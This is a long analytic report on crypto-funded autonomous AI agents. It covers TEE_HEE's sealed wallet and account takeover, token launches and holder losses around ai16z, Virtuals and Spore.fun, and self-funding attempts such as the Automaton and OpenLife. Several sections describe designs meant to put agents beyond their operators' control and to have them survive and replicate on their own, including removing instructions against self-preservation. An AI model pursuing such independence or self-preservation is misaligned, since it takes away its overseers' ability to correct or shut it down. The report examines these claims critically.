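All of this depends on the hardware being secure. In 2024 Phala said that not even a hacker with physical access to the machine could tamper with the agent. Since 2025, security researchers have reported weaknesses in the TEEs of major chip makers. These weaknesses matter most when the TEE is supposed to keep out the machine's owner.

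### The TEE_HEE experiment

TEE_HEE was the first widely noticed attempt to put an agent's money and public voice out of its makers' control. Members of Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research company Flashbots, started it at 3:16 p.m. California time on 29 October 2024, according to Phala. They announced it an hour later and published the code at 7:19 p.m., so for the first few hours outsiders had to take its independence on trust.

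Handing over the wallet was easy. The program generated an Ethereum key inside the TEE and never sent it out. The X account was harder, because people had created it and a social network offers several ways to regain an account. Nous Research describes the handover:

1. The program opened a web browser inside the TEE. The developers typed in the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery options. The program checked that there were none, then changed the password to one it had generated itself.
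2. It logged in to X and set a new password there too. It replaced the linked email address with the Cock.li one, so that nobody else could ask X for a password reset, and removed any linked phone number and connected apps. It also logged out every other device.
3. It obtained an access token, which let it read, post and send direct messages through X's interface for software.

Right after resetting the password, the program produced an attestation with the X account's name in the field for added data. Given the published code, an attestation containing that name could exist only after the program had taken over the account.

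Some people outside the TEE could still influence the agent. The developers considered running a mail server inside it but chose Cock.li, partly because its password page was easy to automate. Cock.li's staff could presumably have read a password-reset email from X. The language model also ran outside the TEE. TEE_HEE sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it trusted OpenRouter to do this faithfully.

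The developers also set the program to print the account credentials, seven days after launch, to a log that its administrator could read, so that the humans could recover the account or pass it to another AI. Nous Research does not say whether the program would also release the Ethereum key, or what would happen to any money in the wallet if the machine stopped for good. The post also acknowledged that the developers could "simply pull the power plug on the single machine that runs it".

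For that week, the claim was fairly modest. No human could post as TEE_HEE or spend its ether, provided that the hardware, the code and a few outside companies behaved as expected. The post used grander language, comparing other agents to puppets and calling for readers to set their "pet rock" free.

Nous Research wrote that TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes, but a critic quoted a version of the team's text in which it posted for about 20 minutes every two hours. The critic also wrote that the agent did not reply to comments. An outsider launched a token in the agent's name 34 minutes after the announcement and sent some to its wallet. Neither Nous Research nor the critic reports that the agent ever made a payment, so it may never have used its exclusive power to spend.

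### How TEE_HEE ended

*Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, a critique signed "Dead Chain(aka Ethereum) Anonymous User", says that somebody reported TEE_HEE to X, which suspended its account and blocked access to it for six days. It concludes that the supposedly autonomous AI "was killed in one day by human".

The author had reasons to exaggerate. In the same post, the author introduced a competing agent, Brick, along with a token, and complained at length that TEE_HEE's team had hurt traders by calling the outsider's token a scam. The author also suspected, without giving evidence, that the team was behind the phishing label that Etherscan, a site for looking up Ethereum transactions, had put on the token. But followers of a well-known X account can easily notice its suspension, so inventing one would be risky.

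The numbers fit the seven-day timer, since an account that X suspended after one day would have had six days left before the program released its passwords. The author may have counted those days in advance, because Brick's attestation, which the post reproduces, contains a certificate from 3 November 2024, two days before the timer was due to run out.

The team's report covers events only up to the launch. It gives the planned end date, 5 November, but not what happened that day or whether anyone restarted the agent. It does not conflict with the critic's report, because Nous Research had claimed that its developers could not interfere with the agent's X account, and the critic does not report that they logged in or posted anything. The people who silenced TEE_HEE worked for X or had complained to it.

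"Killed" therefore overstates what the suspension did. X could prevent the agent from posting, but that gave nobody access to the wallet's key, and the program may have kept running with its ether intact. Still, the critic had found a serious gap in the project's reasoning. Nous Research had written that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". By that standard the X account was never TEE_HEE's property, since the agent could not stop X from suspending it. The wallet came closer to being its property because no company can suspend an Ethereum address, although the developers could have turned off the only machine that held the key.

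### Sealed keys after TEE_HEE

Brick was an attempt to fix this weakness by not relying on a social network account. It ran in an Amazon enclave and wrote its messages into Ethereum transactions to an address that nobody controls. A Telegram channel and an X account only copied the messages, so if X suspended the account, fans could open another. The author listed three things that could silence Brick: the failure of Ethereum, an empty wallet, or someone shutting down the virtual machine.

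The author planned to remain anonymous and withdraw after the launch, reasoning that an autonomous agent should have no creator. But someone had to rent the machine from Amazon, and that person can turn it off even if readers don't know who it is.

Brick's attestation also proves much less than TEE_HEE's. Amazon's format has fields where a program can include a public key or other data, but they are empty in the document the author published, and the author does not point to any source code. The attestation shows that an Amazon enclave ran a program with a certain hash, but not what the program does or whether the key to Brick's wallet was created in the enclave. The attestation would look the same if the human who launched Brick had a copy of the key.

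Sealing the key also does not protect an agent from manipulation, because someone who can get the agent to make a payment by sending it messages does not need the key. Suzuki notes that Spore.fun, a later project, keeps its agents' keys in TEEs, and that trolls still got one agent to repeat a phrase by feeding it the same words over and over.

Suzuki proposed something different in August 2026, which was to make the key part of what the agent is. The previous arrangements treat the key as something an agent has, so an operator could replace the model behind a wallet without anyone noticing. In Suzuki's system, the private key determines the weights of the agent's neural network:

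W = HKDF(sk, tag)

Here sk is the private key, tag is a fixed label, and HKDF is a standard function that turns one secret into as many random-looking bytes as a program needs. It produces 1,664 bytes for this network, enough for 416 weights. The network is untrained and far smaller than a language model, with five inputs, five outputs and a memory of 16 numbers.

When the agent registers on the Solana blockchain, it submits a zero-knowledge proof that its public key and a hash of its weights come from the same secret. A smart contract stores the key and the hash. The contract accepts each later step only if the agent signs its new state and proves that it got there from the previous state, using weights that match the stored hash.

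Suzuki tested this on a Solana test network whose coins have no value. One agent ran for 2.36 days. Its host had to resume it twice, but the contract rejected none of its steps. When Suzuki swapped in different weights, the contract rejected them. Agents with different keys behaved differently, and two with the same key behaved identically.

The advantage over a TEE is that the link between key and agent depends on cryptography and correctly written software rather than on a chip maker's promises. Suzuki also permanently gave up the ability to change the contracts, which anyone can check on the blockchain. This settles who may update the on-chain rules far more firmly than TEE_HEE or Brick did.

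Suzuki's scheme does not solve the custody problem. The private key sits unencrypted on one computer, and Suzuki acknowledges that whoever obtains it has the agent's full authority. There is no way to recover from a theft. Because the weights derive from the key, a thief could also recreate the agent's network exactly. Suzuki suggests combining the scheme with a TEE, or dividing the key among several machines so that none ever holds all of it. Nous Research had dismissed the second option in 2024, arguing that only secure hardware could give an AI exclusive ownership of anything.

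One extension of Suzuki's experiment gives the agent an account controlled by the contract, which deducts a small fee for each step the agent takes. Anyone can add coins, but the contract has no instruction for withdrawing them, so neither the operator nor a thief with the key can take them out. The agent can spend them only on these fees.

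## Who launches the tokens and who gets the proceeds

Keeping a private key away from humans protects only the money that reaches the agent's wallet. Much more money goes into the tokens that people launch in agents' names, and traders mostly pay it to one another. In November 2025, AIXBT, a public agent that gives trading tips, had 421,080 token holders and $3,393 in its own wallet (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026, *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*).

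### How a launch pays its creator

The creator of a token can keep part of the supply, buy early while the price is low, or collect a share of the fee on every trade.

Many launch services sell tokens along a bonding curve, a formula in the contract that raises the price as more tokens sell. Suppose a contract creates a million tokens, gives the creator 200,000 of them for nothing and sells the other 800,000 at this price:

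p(s) = s / 1,000,000 dollars

Here s is the number of tokens sold so far, and those tokens cost s²/2,000,000 dollars in total. The first 100,000 cost $5,000, the last 100,000 cost $75,000, and all 800,000 bring in $320,000.

The price is then 80 cents. Price-tracking websites multiply this price by the million tokens in existence and show a "fully diluted valuation" of $800,000, although buyers have paid in less than half that.

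The contract in this example also buys tokens back at the price on the curve. If the creator now sells the 200,000 free tokens, the price falls to 60 cents and the creator collects $140,000. That leaves $180,000 in the contract for buyers who paid $320,000, so together they lose the $140,000 that the creator collected, and the last to sell get nothing.

The creator also earns trading fees. If the fee is 1% of each trade, the creator gets half of it, and traders swap $2 million worth of tokens in a week, the creator earns $10,000 whether the price rises or falls.

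None of this money has to go to the agent. Whoever sets up the launch chooses which address gets the reserved tokens and which gets the fees. To tell whether a token enriched an agent or the people around it, we need to know who deployed the contract, who held the early supply, who received the fees, and who could move the treasury (the assets the project holds in the agent's name).

### ai16z, a fund with an AI in charge

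The token ai16z appeared on Solana in October 2024. Nelson (2024) reported in CoinDesk that the project was presented as an investment fund run entirely by an AI agent, with the aim of "flipping a16z", the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The agent was called Marc AIndreessen, after one of the firm's founders, and token holders would be able to influence it. The project's human founder was Shaw Walters, whose team also wrote ElizaOS, the open-source framework that other developers used to build many later agents.

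The ai16z token's market value peaked at $2.7 billion on 9 January 2025, according to Yu and colleagues, while the fund never held more than $23 million. At that peak, buyers were paying about $118 for each dollar in the fund, and one of the fund's three largest holdings was the ai16z token itself.

Anyone could see the treasury's address and its trades, but not who made the trades. ElizaOS agents get the ability to trade from optional plugins, and outsiders cannot check which plugins a particular agent uses. The ElizaOS team told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, which is hard to reconcile with a fund that an AI manages completely.

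In April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, a token buyer who lives in Spain, brought a class action in federal court in New York on behalf of everyone who had bought the token. According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, he cited a Protos report, published six days after the launch, that humans were operating the agent, and he accused people close to the project of profiting from inside knowledge.

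One of these accusations concerns a second token, which Walters's project backed in November 2024. It was named after Eliza, the project's conversational agent, and came days after somebody else had launched a token with the same name. The Block's *Competing AI agent tokens within ai16z community cause debate as prices whipsaw* reports that Walters said the earlier token had front-run his plans, and that he added an airdrop (a free distribution of tokens) for its holders. He told Nelson that an unnamed "partner" had created the new token. Pikabea alleged that Walters had worked on it for at least two weeks while publicly denying plans for a new coin, and that a wallet linked to a managing partner sold its holdings just before the announcement. The earlier token lost about 87% of its value.

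Pikabea's complaint about the token's supply is easier to check. In autumn 2025 the project replaced ai16z with a new token, elizaOS. Pikabea alleged that the supply rose from 1.1 billion to 11 billion and that existing holders received only 60% of the new tokens, with the rest going to private investors, the team and entities that the defendants controlled. The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025) gives the exchange rate as six new tokens for each old one. Six times 1.1 billion is 6.6 billion, or 60% of 11 billion, which matches Pikabea's figure. Someone who owned 1% of the old supply therefore owned 0.6% of the new one. Pikabea said that the project had not disclosed this dilution beforehand. The exchange rate was public by late September, but holders couldn't work out from it alone how many tokens other people would get.

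The parties settled by August 2026. Walters called the claim ridiculous, but said that the project couldn't afford to fight it and had given a group of holders its remaining treasury and available funds, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). No court ruled on whether the agent had ever run the fund, but people decided what finally happened to the treasury. Walters also said that he owns the intellectual property and will never launch another token linked to Eliza. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's total value at about $305,000 and reported that Walters says he owns none of it.

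### Virtuals and Luna

Virtuals Protocol began selling agent tokens on bonding curves in October 2024 and had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025. Buyers pay in the platform's own token, VIRTUAL, which they must buy first. Once an agent's token reaches a set valuation, it moves from the curve to an ordinary exchange, where it also trades against VIRTUAL.

This arrangement benefits VIRTUAL's holders whichever agent is popular. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of blockchains and AI agents, compares 13 agent projects with listed tokens. In that comparison, Virtuals accounts for about 90% of the combined market value, or $409 million, while most tokens of individual applications are worth less than $1 million in total.

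Virtuals represents each agent with an NFT, a unique token that serves as the agent's identity and has a blockchain account attached. Under the standard for these accounts, ERC-6551, whoever holds the NFT controls the account. The agent may propose payments, but if the developer or the platform holds the NFT, humans control the money.

Luna, the virtual pop idol, is the best-known agent on Virtuals. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) quotes a December 2024 post from Luna's account saying that transparency and self-auditing "align with my goals for the future of AI". Buyers can't learn from that post who holds Luna's NFT, who first held its tokens or who collects the fees. Yu and colleagues left all Virtuals agents out of their profit calculations because someone who holds VIRTUAL may be using it to trade any agent on the platform. The platform's design explains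 how a human could control Luna's money, but who profited is still an open question.

The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that most of its agents make basic connections to other services and that "not a ton" had advanced execution. Token prices did not reflect these limits. The token of Axelrod, a trading agent, had a peak market value of $22.7 million, about 10,000 times the most its treasury ever held. Yu and colleagues report the same ratio for Vader AI, but their figures give about 5,200. Established crypto lending and exchange services have ratios below 1.

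### Tokens launched by strangers

An agent's makers cannot stop outsiders from launching a token in its name. The creators of TEE_HEE, the agent with a sealed wallet, announced it in October 2024, and 34 minutes later someone using an unknown address created the token TEE on Ethereum. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reports that the token's market value approached $50 million within six hours and soon fell back to $20 million.

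Traders took a payment as a sign that the token was genuine. TEE_HEE had published its wallet address in its first post. According to an X user whom ChainCatcher cites, the first address to send money there had bought the token very early and still held most of what it had bought. Other traders noticed and rushed to buy. Anybody can send coins to a public address, so the payment proved nothing about the agent, but it could have been a cheap way to raise the price.

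TEE_HEE's account said it had no connection with any token, and Phala claimed that the attestation made this easy to verify. An attestation can show that the program inside the TEE contains no code for launching a token, but it can't rule out that one of the humans involved launched one from a private address. There is no evidence that any of them did. The sealed key gave TEE_HEE sole control of whatever strangers sent to its wallet, but no control over the token that carried its name.

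Automatic launch services have since made such tokens routine. The user supplies a name and a picture, and the service creates the contract. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), since updated with data to 1 September 2026, counted 69 projects that help agents issue tokens or raise money. An agent can send the request itself, much as it sends a payment. The blockchain then records the agent's address as the creator, even if a person told it to launch the token.

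### Spore.fun, where agents had to sell tokens to reproduce

Spore.fun made token sales a condition of survival. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala launched it on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents", and Phala advertises it as evolution "without human intervention". The main study of it is by Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, who wanted to know whether software exposed to real markets would keep producing novelty in a way that sealed laboratory simulations had not. They describe this life cycle:

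1. A new agent starts from a "genome", a file of settings such as how often it posts and how it words its prompts. It runs inside a TEE, which also holds its keys.
2. It launches its own token through Pump.fun, a launch service on Solana, and promotes the token on X.
3. It pays for its computing from its token treasury. The computers belong to Phala's network, so the experiment's creators also built the service that charges the rent.
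4. If the token's fully diluted valuation reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. It copies its genome with random changes, creates a wallet for the child and launches the child's token.
5. An agent that does not reach that valuation in the time allowed, for instance 14 days, shuts itself down.

Chaffer and colleagues add that an agent could have two offspring when it reached the threshold, and that holders of the parent's token voted on the offspring's characteristics and purpose. They write that a failed agent's assets went back to its parent, whereas Hu and Rong mention a communal treasury.

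The threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because it is based on the token's valuation, which can be higher than the amount buyers have paid in. On the bonding curve in the example above, the valuation reaches $500,000 when buyers have paid in $125,000.

Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, all but 946 of them replies, traced token launches and trades on Solana, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each.

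The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, followed by six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. A limit of two children each would have allowed only four agents in the third generation, so the developers either changed that rule or did not enforce it. By May 2025 all 13 descendants were dead. The original survived, with a token valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet.

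Many of the early gains went to snipers, which are traders or bots that buy new tokens the moment they appear. The wallets that paid for the children's launches were public, so snipers watched them and bought up the cheap tokens at the bottom of the curve before ordinary buyers could. The developers responded by spreading the money over seven candidate launches and keeping the one that snipers had affected least, but legitimate buyers complained that they had lost out too. A third version launched candidates at random, dropped any with suspicious early trading and published the address only when the buyers looked genuine. Hu and Rong consider these changes, which humans wrote, crucial to the survival of later generations.

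Adam and Eve had identical genomes but soon diverged. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their offspring, Adam posted that he wanted no "human-interaction features" in his bloodline, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the conversations stored in each agent's memory, not to conscious intent. Tong then turned the two positions into rules. Adam's descendants would launch tokens without protection from snipers. Eve's would accept human proposals, cap what any one person could contribute, and set aside fixed portions of the treasury for trading liquidity, running costs and a share of profits for the parent.

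Spore.fun does better than ai16z on the four questions. The agents' own programs deployed the contracts and held the treasury keys, so no human could simply withdraw the money unless the TEE was breached or the code allowed it. But snipers bought much of the early supply, part of the treasury went to Phala's network as rent, and the developers kept a switch that could shut down any agent.

The study covers only five generations in a few months, too few to show lasting evolution, and Hu and Rong say the experiment did not achieve it. The posts came only from the original agent. The interviews were with people who had built the system, and Phala supplied some of the data. Hu and Rong mention significant gains for some traders and imply losses for others, but do not estimate either.

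### What token holders gained and lost

The best figures on profits come from Yu and colleagues, two of whom work for the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital. They studied 11 agent projects on Solana and the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens. They recorded each wallet's balance at the end of each day, treating an increase as a purchase at that day's median price and a decrease as a sale. They then matched the oldest purchases with the earliest sales and valued the remaining tokens at the current price.

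At the latest snapshot, in February 2026, the wallets had a combined net loss of $191.7 million, and about 62% of them had lost money. The top 1% of the profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) had made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. Total gains were therefore about $2.2 billion and total losses about $2.4 billion, so most of the money that some holders lost had gone to others.

The table shows ai16z, which had the most wallets, and the five projects with the largest combined gains or losses. Yu and colleagues give the combined result for Truth Terminal and Zerebro. The other figures are each project's average per wallet multiplied by its number of wallets.

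| Project | Wallets | Median result | Wallets with a loss | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$3.93 | 66.6% | about −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | −$0.01 | 53.8% | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | 65.8% | +$8.4 million |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | −$1.85 | 63.5% | about −$23.7 million |
| ICM | 20,745 | −$21.05 | 76.2% | about −$15.0 million |
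| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | 78.1% | about −$165.8 million |

The typical loss in these projects was small, between a cent and $30. The combined loss is less reliable, because about 86% of it comes from Aiccelerate DAO, which had barely 1% of the wallets. One wallet there had a calculated loss of $56.7 million, a fifth of the token's peak market value. The owner probably didn't pay that much in cash, and more likely received a large allocation from the project while the price was high, which the method counted as a purchase because it cannot tell the two apart.

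The same flaw hides insiders' profits. If a founder receives free tokens worth $1 million and sells them that week for $1 million, the method records no profit. Gains may therefore be more concentrated than the study shows.

Agent tokens fell by 93% on average from their peaks. SOL, the currency of the blockchain they traded on, fell by 54% from peak to trough in the same period, so the general fall in crypto prices explains only part of their decline.

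Shen and colleagues studied a wider market of 979 tokens related to AI and blockchains, worth $16 billion in September 2026. The top tenth accounted for 91.1% of that value. Of 275 tokens the team had listed in April 2025, 80 no longer traded 17 months later, and the 275 together had lost 36.4% of their value. Agent tokens probably fared worse than these figures suggest, because three quarters of the market's value belongs to infrastructure such as computing networks, and the study left out 216 tokens listed only as AI memecoins.

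### Holders in court

Pikabea sued Walters, Eliza Labs, another individual and the AI16Z DAO, the organisation of token holders that was supposed to govern the fund. He did not sue the agent, Marc AIndreessen, although the project said it managed the money. He alleged deceptive practices and false advertising under New York and California law, as well as negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment. None of these claims required him to show that the token was a security like a company share.

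That helped, because American regulators had taken a narrow view of their own role. In February 2025, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investments, said that typical memecoins are not securities and that federal securities law does not protect their buyers. The statement does not bind courts, and a token marketed as a stake in a managed fund may not be a typical memecoin. In practice, though, it left holders relying mainly on private lawsuits.

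Pikabea's lawyers identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses. Figures from Yu and colleagues imply about 215,000 for the same project, most with losses too small to justify an individual lawsuit.

Another class action concerns Zerebro, an AI agent whose token also rose in the boom. The ABA Journal, citing Law.com, reports that buyers accuse its founders of secretly controlling the supply, running an undisclosed trading operation and leaving with millions of dollars as the price collapsed. If the allegations are true, the founders' own gains may have contributed to the positive result for Zerebro's token holders in the table, because founders who traded through ordinary-looking wallets would be counted as holders.

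### Does a token give an agent its own capital?

Promoters argue that an agent cannot get a bank loan, but anyone in the world can buy its token. The proceeds can go straight to an address that only the agent controls, so it raises money without asking an owner. Spore.fun showed that this can happen. The gains of early traders don't refute the argument, because people also make fortunes trading company shares, and the company still keeps what it raised when it first sold them.

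An agent gets money from a launch only if the launch assigns tokens or fees to the agent's address and nobody else can empty that address. Of the cases here, only Spore.fun clearly came close to meeting both conditions. The ai16z treasury had shrunk from $23 million to $138,957 by the end of November 2025, and people then gave away what was left. Yu and colleagues calculate that the 11 treasuries made a combined profit of $34.3 million, but their method counts a transfer out of a treasury as a sale, so part of this profit may be tokens that somebody moved rather than sold.

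Even when an agent receives the tokens, their value depends on other people continuing to buy them. Hu and Rong don't say how much of the surviving Spore.fun agent's $114,072 was in its own token. An agent that holds mostly its own token has to sell some whenever rent is due, and each sale lowers the price. On Spore.fun, a lower price also reduced the valuation that determined whether the agent could reproduce.

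## Can an agent pay for itself?

Paid work would give an agent steadier income than selling its own token. If income from work covered its running costs, the agent would be self-funding, and its operator could no longer stop it by refusing to pay. Developers often make the weaker claim that an agent pays its own bills, which may mean only that it makes the payments from a balance a person filled.

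### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the threshold for self-funding as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is everything the agent earns over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is the average amount it can expect to earn. The right-hand side adds up the costs of inference (running the language model), outside tools, the rented server and its storage, blockchain fees, and failures and retries.

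*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese experiment in which six agents each started with $600 and had no assigned task beyond staying in operation. The money was meant to last thirty days, or $20 a day, according to *$600 to Live*, a blog post published in the name of sami, one of the agents. In May the researchers switched to an allowance of $15 a day.

An agent that costs $15 a day to run and earns money only from a $5 book has to sell three copies a day to cover its costs, not counting the payment platform's fee. If it instead earns only a 0.5% fee on trades of its token, traders have to swap $3,000 worth of the token every day.

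Much of an agent's cost can come from just staying on. An OpenLife agent wakes up at regular intervals, rereads its notes and decides whether to do anything. At first it woke every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and each wake-up cost a few cents. According to a second post by sami, these wake-ups used 85% of the budget. If that means $17 of each day's $20, each one cost about six cents. The researchers responded by lengthening the interval.

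An agent can also run out of money even if it meets the condition on average. Suppose an agent has $600, costs $20 a day and makes one $600 sale every 30 days on average, at random times. Its expected revenue equals its costs, but there is about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) that it makes no sale in the first 30 days and runs out of money. Qu and colleagues write that an agent has to keep reserves for bad stretches. A new agent has earned nothing, so somebody else has to supply its first reserve.

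### The Automaton

Conway Research designed its Automaton around the break-even condition. Sigil Wen, the Canadian engineer behind the project, announced it on 17 February 2026 as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) explains the appeal. People who run always-on agents get large inference bills, and Wen proposed to have the agent pay them.

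When a person first starts the program, it generates an Ethereum wallet. It uses the wallet's key to log in to Conway's services and obtain an API key, the credential that lets software use them. From then on it works in a loop, reading its instructions, balance and history, calling a tool, and reading the result. A background process checks the balance between turns.

An automaton's credit balance determines how it runs, according to Conway Research's documentation. With plenty of credit, it uses a leading model. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes up less often and drops tasks it can do without. At the next level down, it uses as little inference as possible and looks for any source of revenue. It stops when the balance reaches zero.

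Automatons use Conway Cloud to rent Linux servers, buy access to language models and register domain names. They pay in stablecoins through x402, without a human account or an identity check. Christopher notes that the internet company Cloudflare already supported x402 for agents buying tools and content. Renting the computer an agent runs on is a different problem, and he wrote that nobody had yet verified that Conway Cloud could do this at a meaningful scale.

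An agent can also use the protocol to earn money, by putting a service online and charging other programs to use it. But agents as a group cannot fund themselves by selling only to one another, because each of them pays outside companies for servers and models. Customers outside the group have to replace that money.

#### Where the money came from

A new wallet is empty until the creator adds money (the documentation's example is $5), and a successful automaton funds the wallet of each copy it makes. Every family of automatons therefore starts with money from the first one's creator, unless a stranger sends some sooner.

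The documentation also describes honest work as "the only path to survival". But the program checks only the balance, so five dollars from the creator keeps an automaton running as long as five dollars from a customer.

Wen was also paying for computing himself. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. He presented this as a sign of demand. TBPN Digest does not report whether Conway was reselling the servers, in which case the agents' payments would have come back to him and his cash shortage was temporary, or whether he was giving computing away and running the automatons on his credit cards.

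#### What the automatons earned

According to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, the project's website said the first automaton was already "earning". The website gave no amount. In the interview, Wen was vague about which methods worked. He argued that agents with a profitable approach, for instance on the prediction market Polymarket, have the same reason to keep quiet as human traders. That is a fair reason not to publish a strategy, but a weaker reason not to publish total revenue and costs, because competitors would learn much less from those totals.

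*Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article published by Tiphis, is presented as the work of an automaton named Fortune Cat. According to the article, Fortune Cat had about $7.61 in credits after more than 230 hours of operation, and none of the 371 worker agents it had started was still running. The article lists writing, paid services and research among "Revenue Models That Actually Work", but it reports no earnings from any of them and ends with a wallet address for tips. It is unclear whether the $7.61 was income or the remains of a deposit.

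Six months after the launch, *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, still described the Automaton as an experiment. It explained how an Automaton could make money but gave no example of one that had.

#### Who an automaton depends on

If an automaton did break even, its creator could no longer stop it by withholding money. It would still depend on Conway, which sells it the server, the model and the domain name. Conway could raise its prices or refuse to serve it.

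Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports a related objection from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who pointed out that these supposedly sovereign agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two highly centralised companies. He also objected to the aim itself, because he thinks lengthening the feedback loop between humans and AI is bad for the world.

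Qu and colleagues, arguing Wen's side, point out that other companies, including OpenRouter, also accept cryptocurrency for inference, and that some cloud services accept it for servers. An automaton can edit its own code, so it could in principle switch suppliers. Similarly, a person who can change jobs still has to work for somebody, but no single employer has complete power over them. The argument is sound, but it applies only to a program that earns enough to have a choice of suppliers.

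### Six agents and a $5 sale

OpenLife is a better test than the Automaton because its researchers published what happened to the money. They built it on OpenClaw and ran its agents on several models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including one that runs locally. The first agent, sami, started on 27 March 2026.

OpenClaw's standard instructions described the program as a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. In late April the researchers removed those instructions and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents then sent many more unprompted messages but did not earn more. None of the six covered its costs before the $600 ran out, and from 9 May the researchers kept them running with the $15 allowance, which they call a basic income.

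Masumori and colleagues give two reasons. The software was not yet good at sustained, self-directed work, and the internet gives agents almost no way to earn money. Websites require phone numbers and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to prove a visitor is human. Readers ignored the agents' mass posting or dismissed it as "slop", and one gig-work marketplace turned out to be a scam. The researchers add that a language model that can competently solve a problem it is given is much worse at finding the problems whose solution would keep it running.

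Around day 79, sami compiled its essays into a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on a payment platform. A stranger bought a copy for $5 on day 85. This was the first income any of the agents had earned outside a task set by the researchers, and it equalled eight hours of the allowance. The researchers had created accounts for the agents, so the payment may well have gone into an account opened by a human.

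A different version of this story circulated later. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reported, from a thread on X, that the team had walked away, that five agents had run out of money and shut down, and that sami had survived by freelancing. It advised readers to treat the details carefully. The researchers' record ends in mid-June, so it doesn't show what happened afterwards, but until then they had repaired failures, monitored the agents and paid all of them an allowance. The later version leaves out the allowance, which makes a subsidised agent look self-employed.

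### A contract with almost no bills

An agent can also approach break-even by having almost no costs. Three members of the OpenLife group tried this in 2022 with a program that contains no language model, described in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024).

Each "creature" is a smart contract that holds its own ether, the currency of Ethereum. It uses a set of numbers, its genome, to draw a branching, coloured figure, which it sells as an NFT to anyone who offers more than its asking price. Once it has enough ether, it makes a copy of itself with small random changes to the genome. Creatures whose pictures sell well therefore have more descendants.

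A contract on Ethereum cannot start a transaction, so the creature cannot reproduce on its own. Somebody with an ordinary account has to call the contract and pay the network fee, though the caller controls only when the copy is made. The contract pays the caller back slightly more than the fee. If the fee were $2 and the contract returned $2.20, for example, a stranger would earn 20 cents by triggering the copy.

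The contract rents no server and buys no inference, and it waits when it has no money. Its makers originally planned to be "on equal footing" with it after launch and to provide only services such as a website. This comes close to removing the operator's power to cut funding. But the paper reports a trial on a test network, where ether has no value. The population there reached 225, so the copying worked, but the trial could not show whether anybody would pay real money for the pictures. The creatures also cannot look for customers, change their product or do anything else that isn't already in their code.

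### Cartoons, shops and radio stations

EigenCloud, which sells infrastructure for AI agents, claims that Sovra, a cartoonist agent that runs in a secure enclave, already covers its costs. Its *From wallet to company* describes Sovra as "growing its own funds, and reinvesting revenue without human intervention" and says it "sustains itself financially", but gives no figures for revenue or costs and does not say who buys the cartoons. The enclave can help show which program controls the money, but checking whether Sovra earns enough to cover its costs would require its accounts.

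Agents have done less well in trials with published figures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the firm Andon Labs to have a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a shop for Anthropic's staff. Claudius lost money over time. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that costs $15 online, and Anthropic lists Claudius's failure to accept among the agent's mistakes. For a second phase, the partners gave Claudius newer models and revised instructions.

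A shop like this tests business sense, which is only part of what an agent needs to fund itself. Anthropic supplied the premises and a building full of curious customers. Claudius could pay for itself only if its profit on the drinks covered the cost of running the model.

Andon Labs also gave each of four models a radio station with a budget of $20. TokenFeed's *Four AIs Given Radio Stations. One Tried to Quit* reports that the stations earned $45 from advertising over six months, an average of less than $2 per station per month. The station run by Google's Gemini earned all of it.

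When agents earn no revenue, operators can make the starting money last longer by spending less. Dutch AI Agency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we’re two* describes coding agents that share one wallet. The four agents originally had a daily budget of €1.50 in total, and the remaining two shared €1 a day. In May 2026 the page estimated that the money already in the wallet would last about 113 days. An agent can run for a long time on €0.50 a day, but that budget pays for very little reasoning about how to earn more.

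The platform build or die publishes *The Graveyard*, a list of agents that have stopped, which had 66 entries. In some cases the deposit ran out, and in others the user shut down a working agent.

### What skilled work would pay

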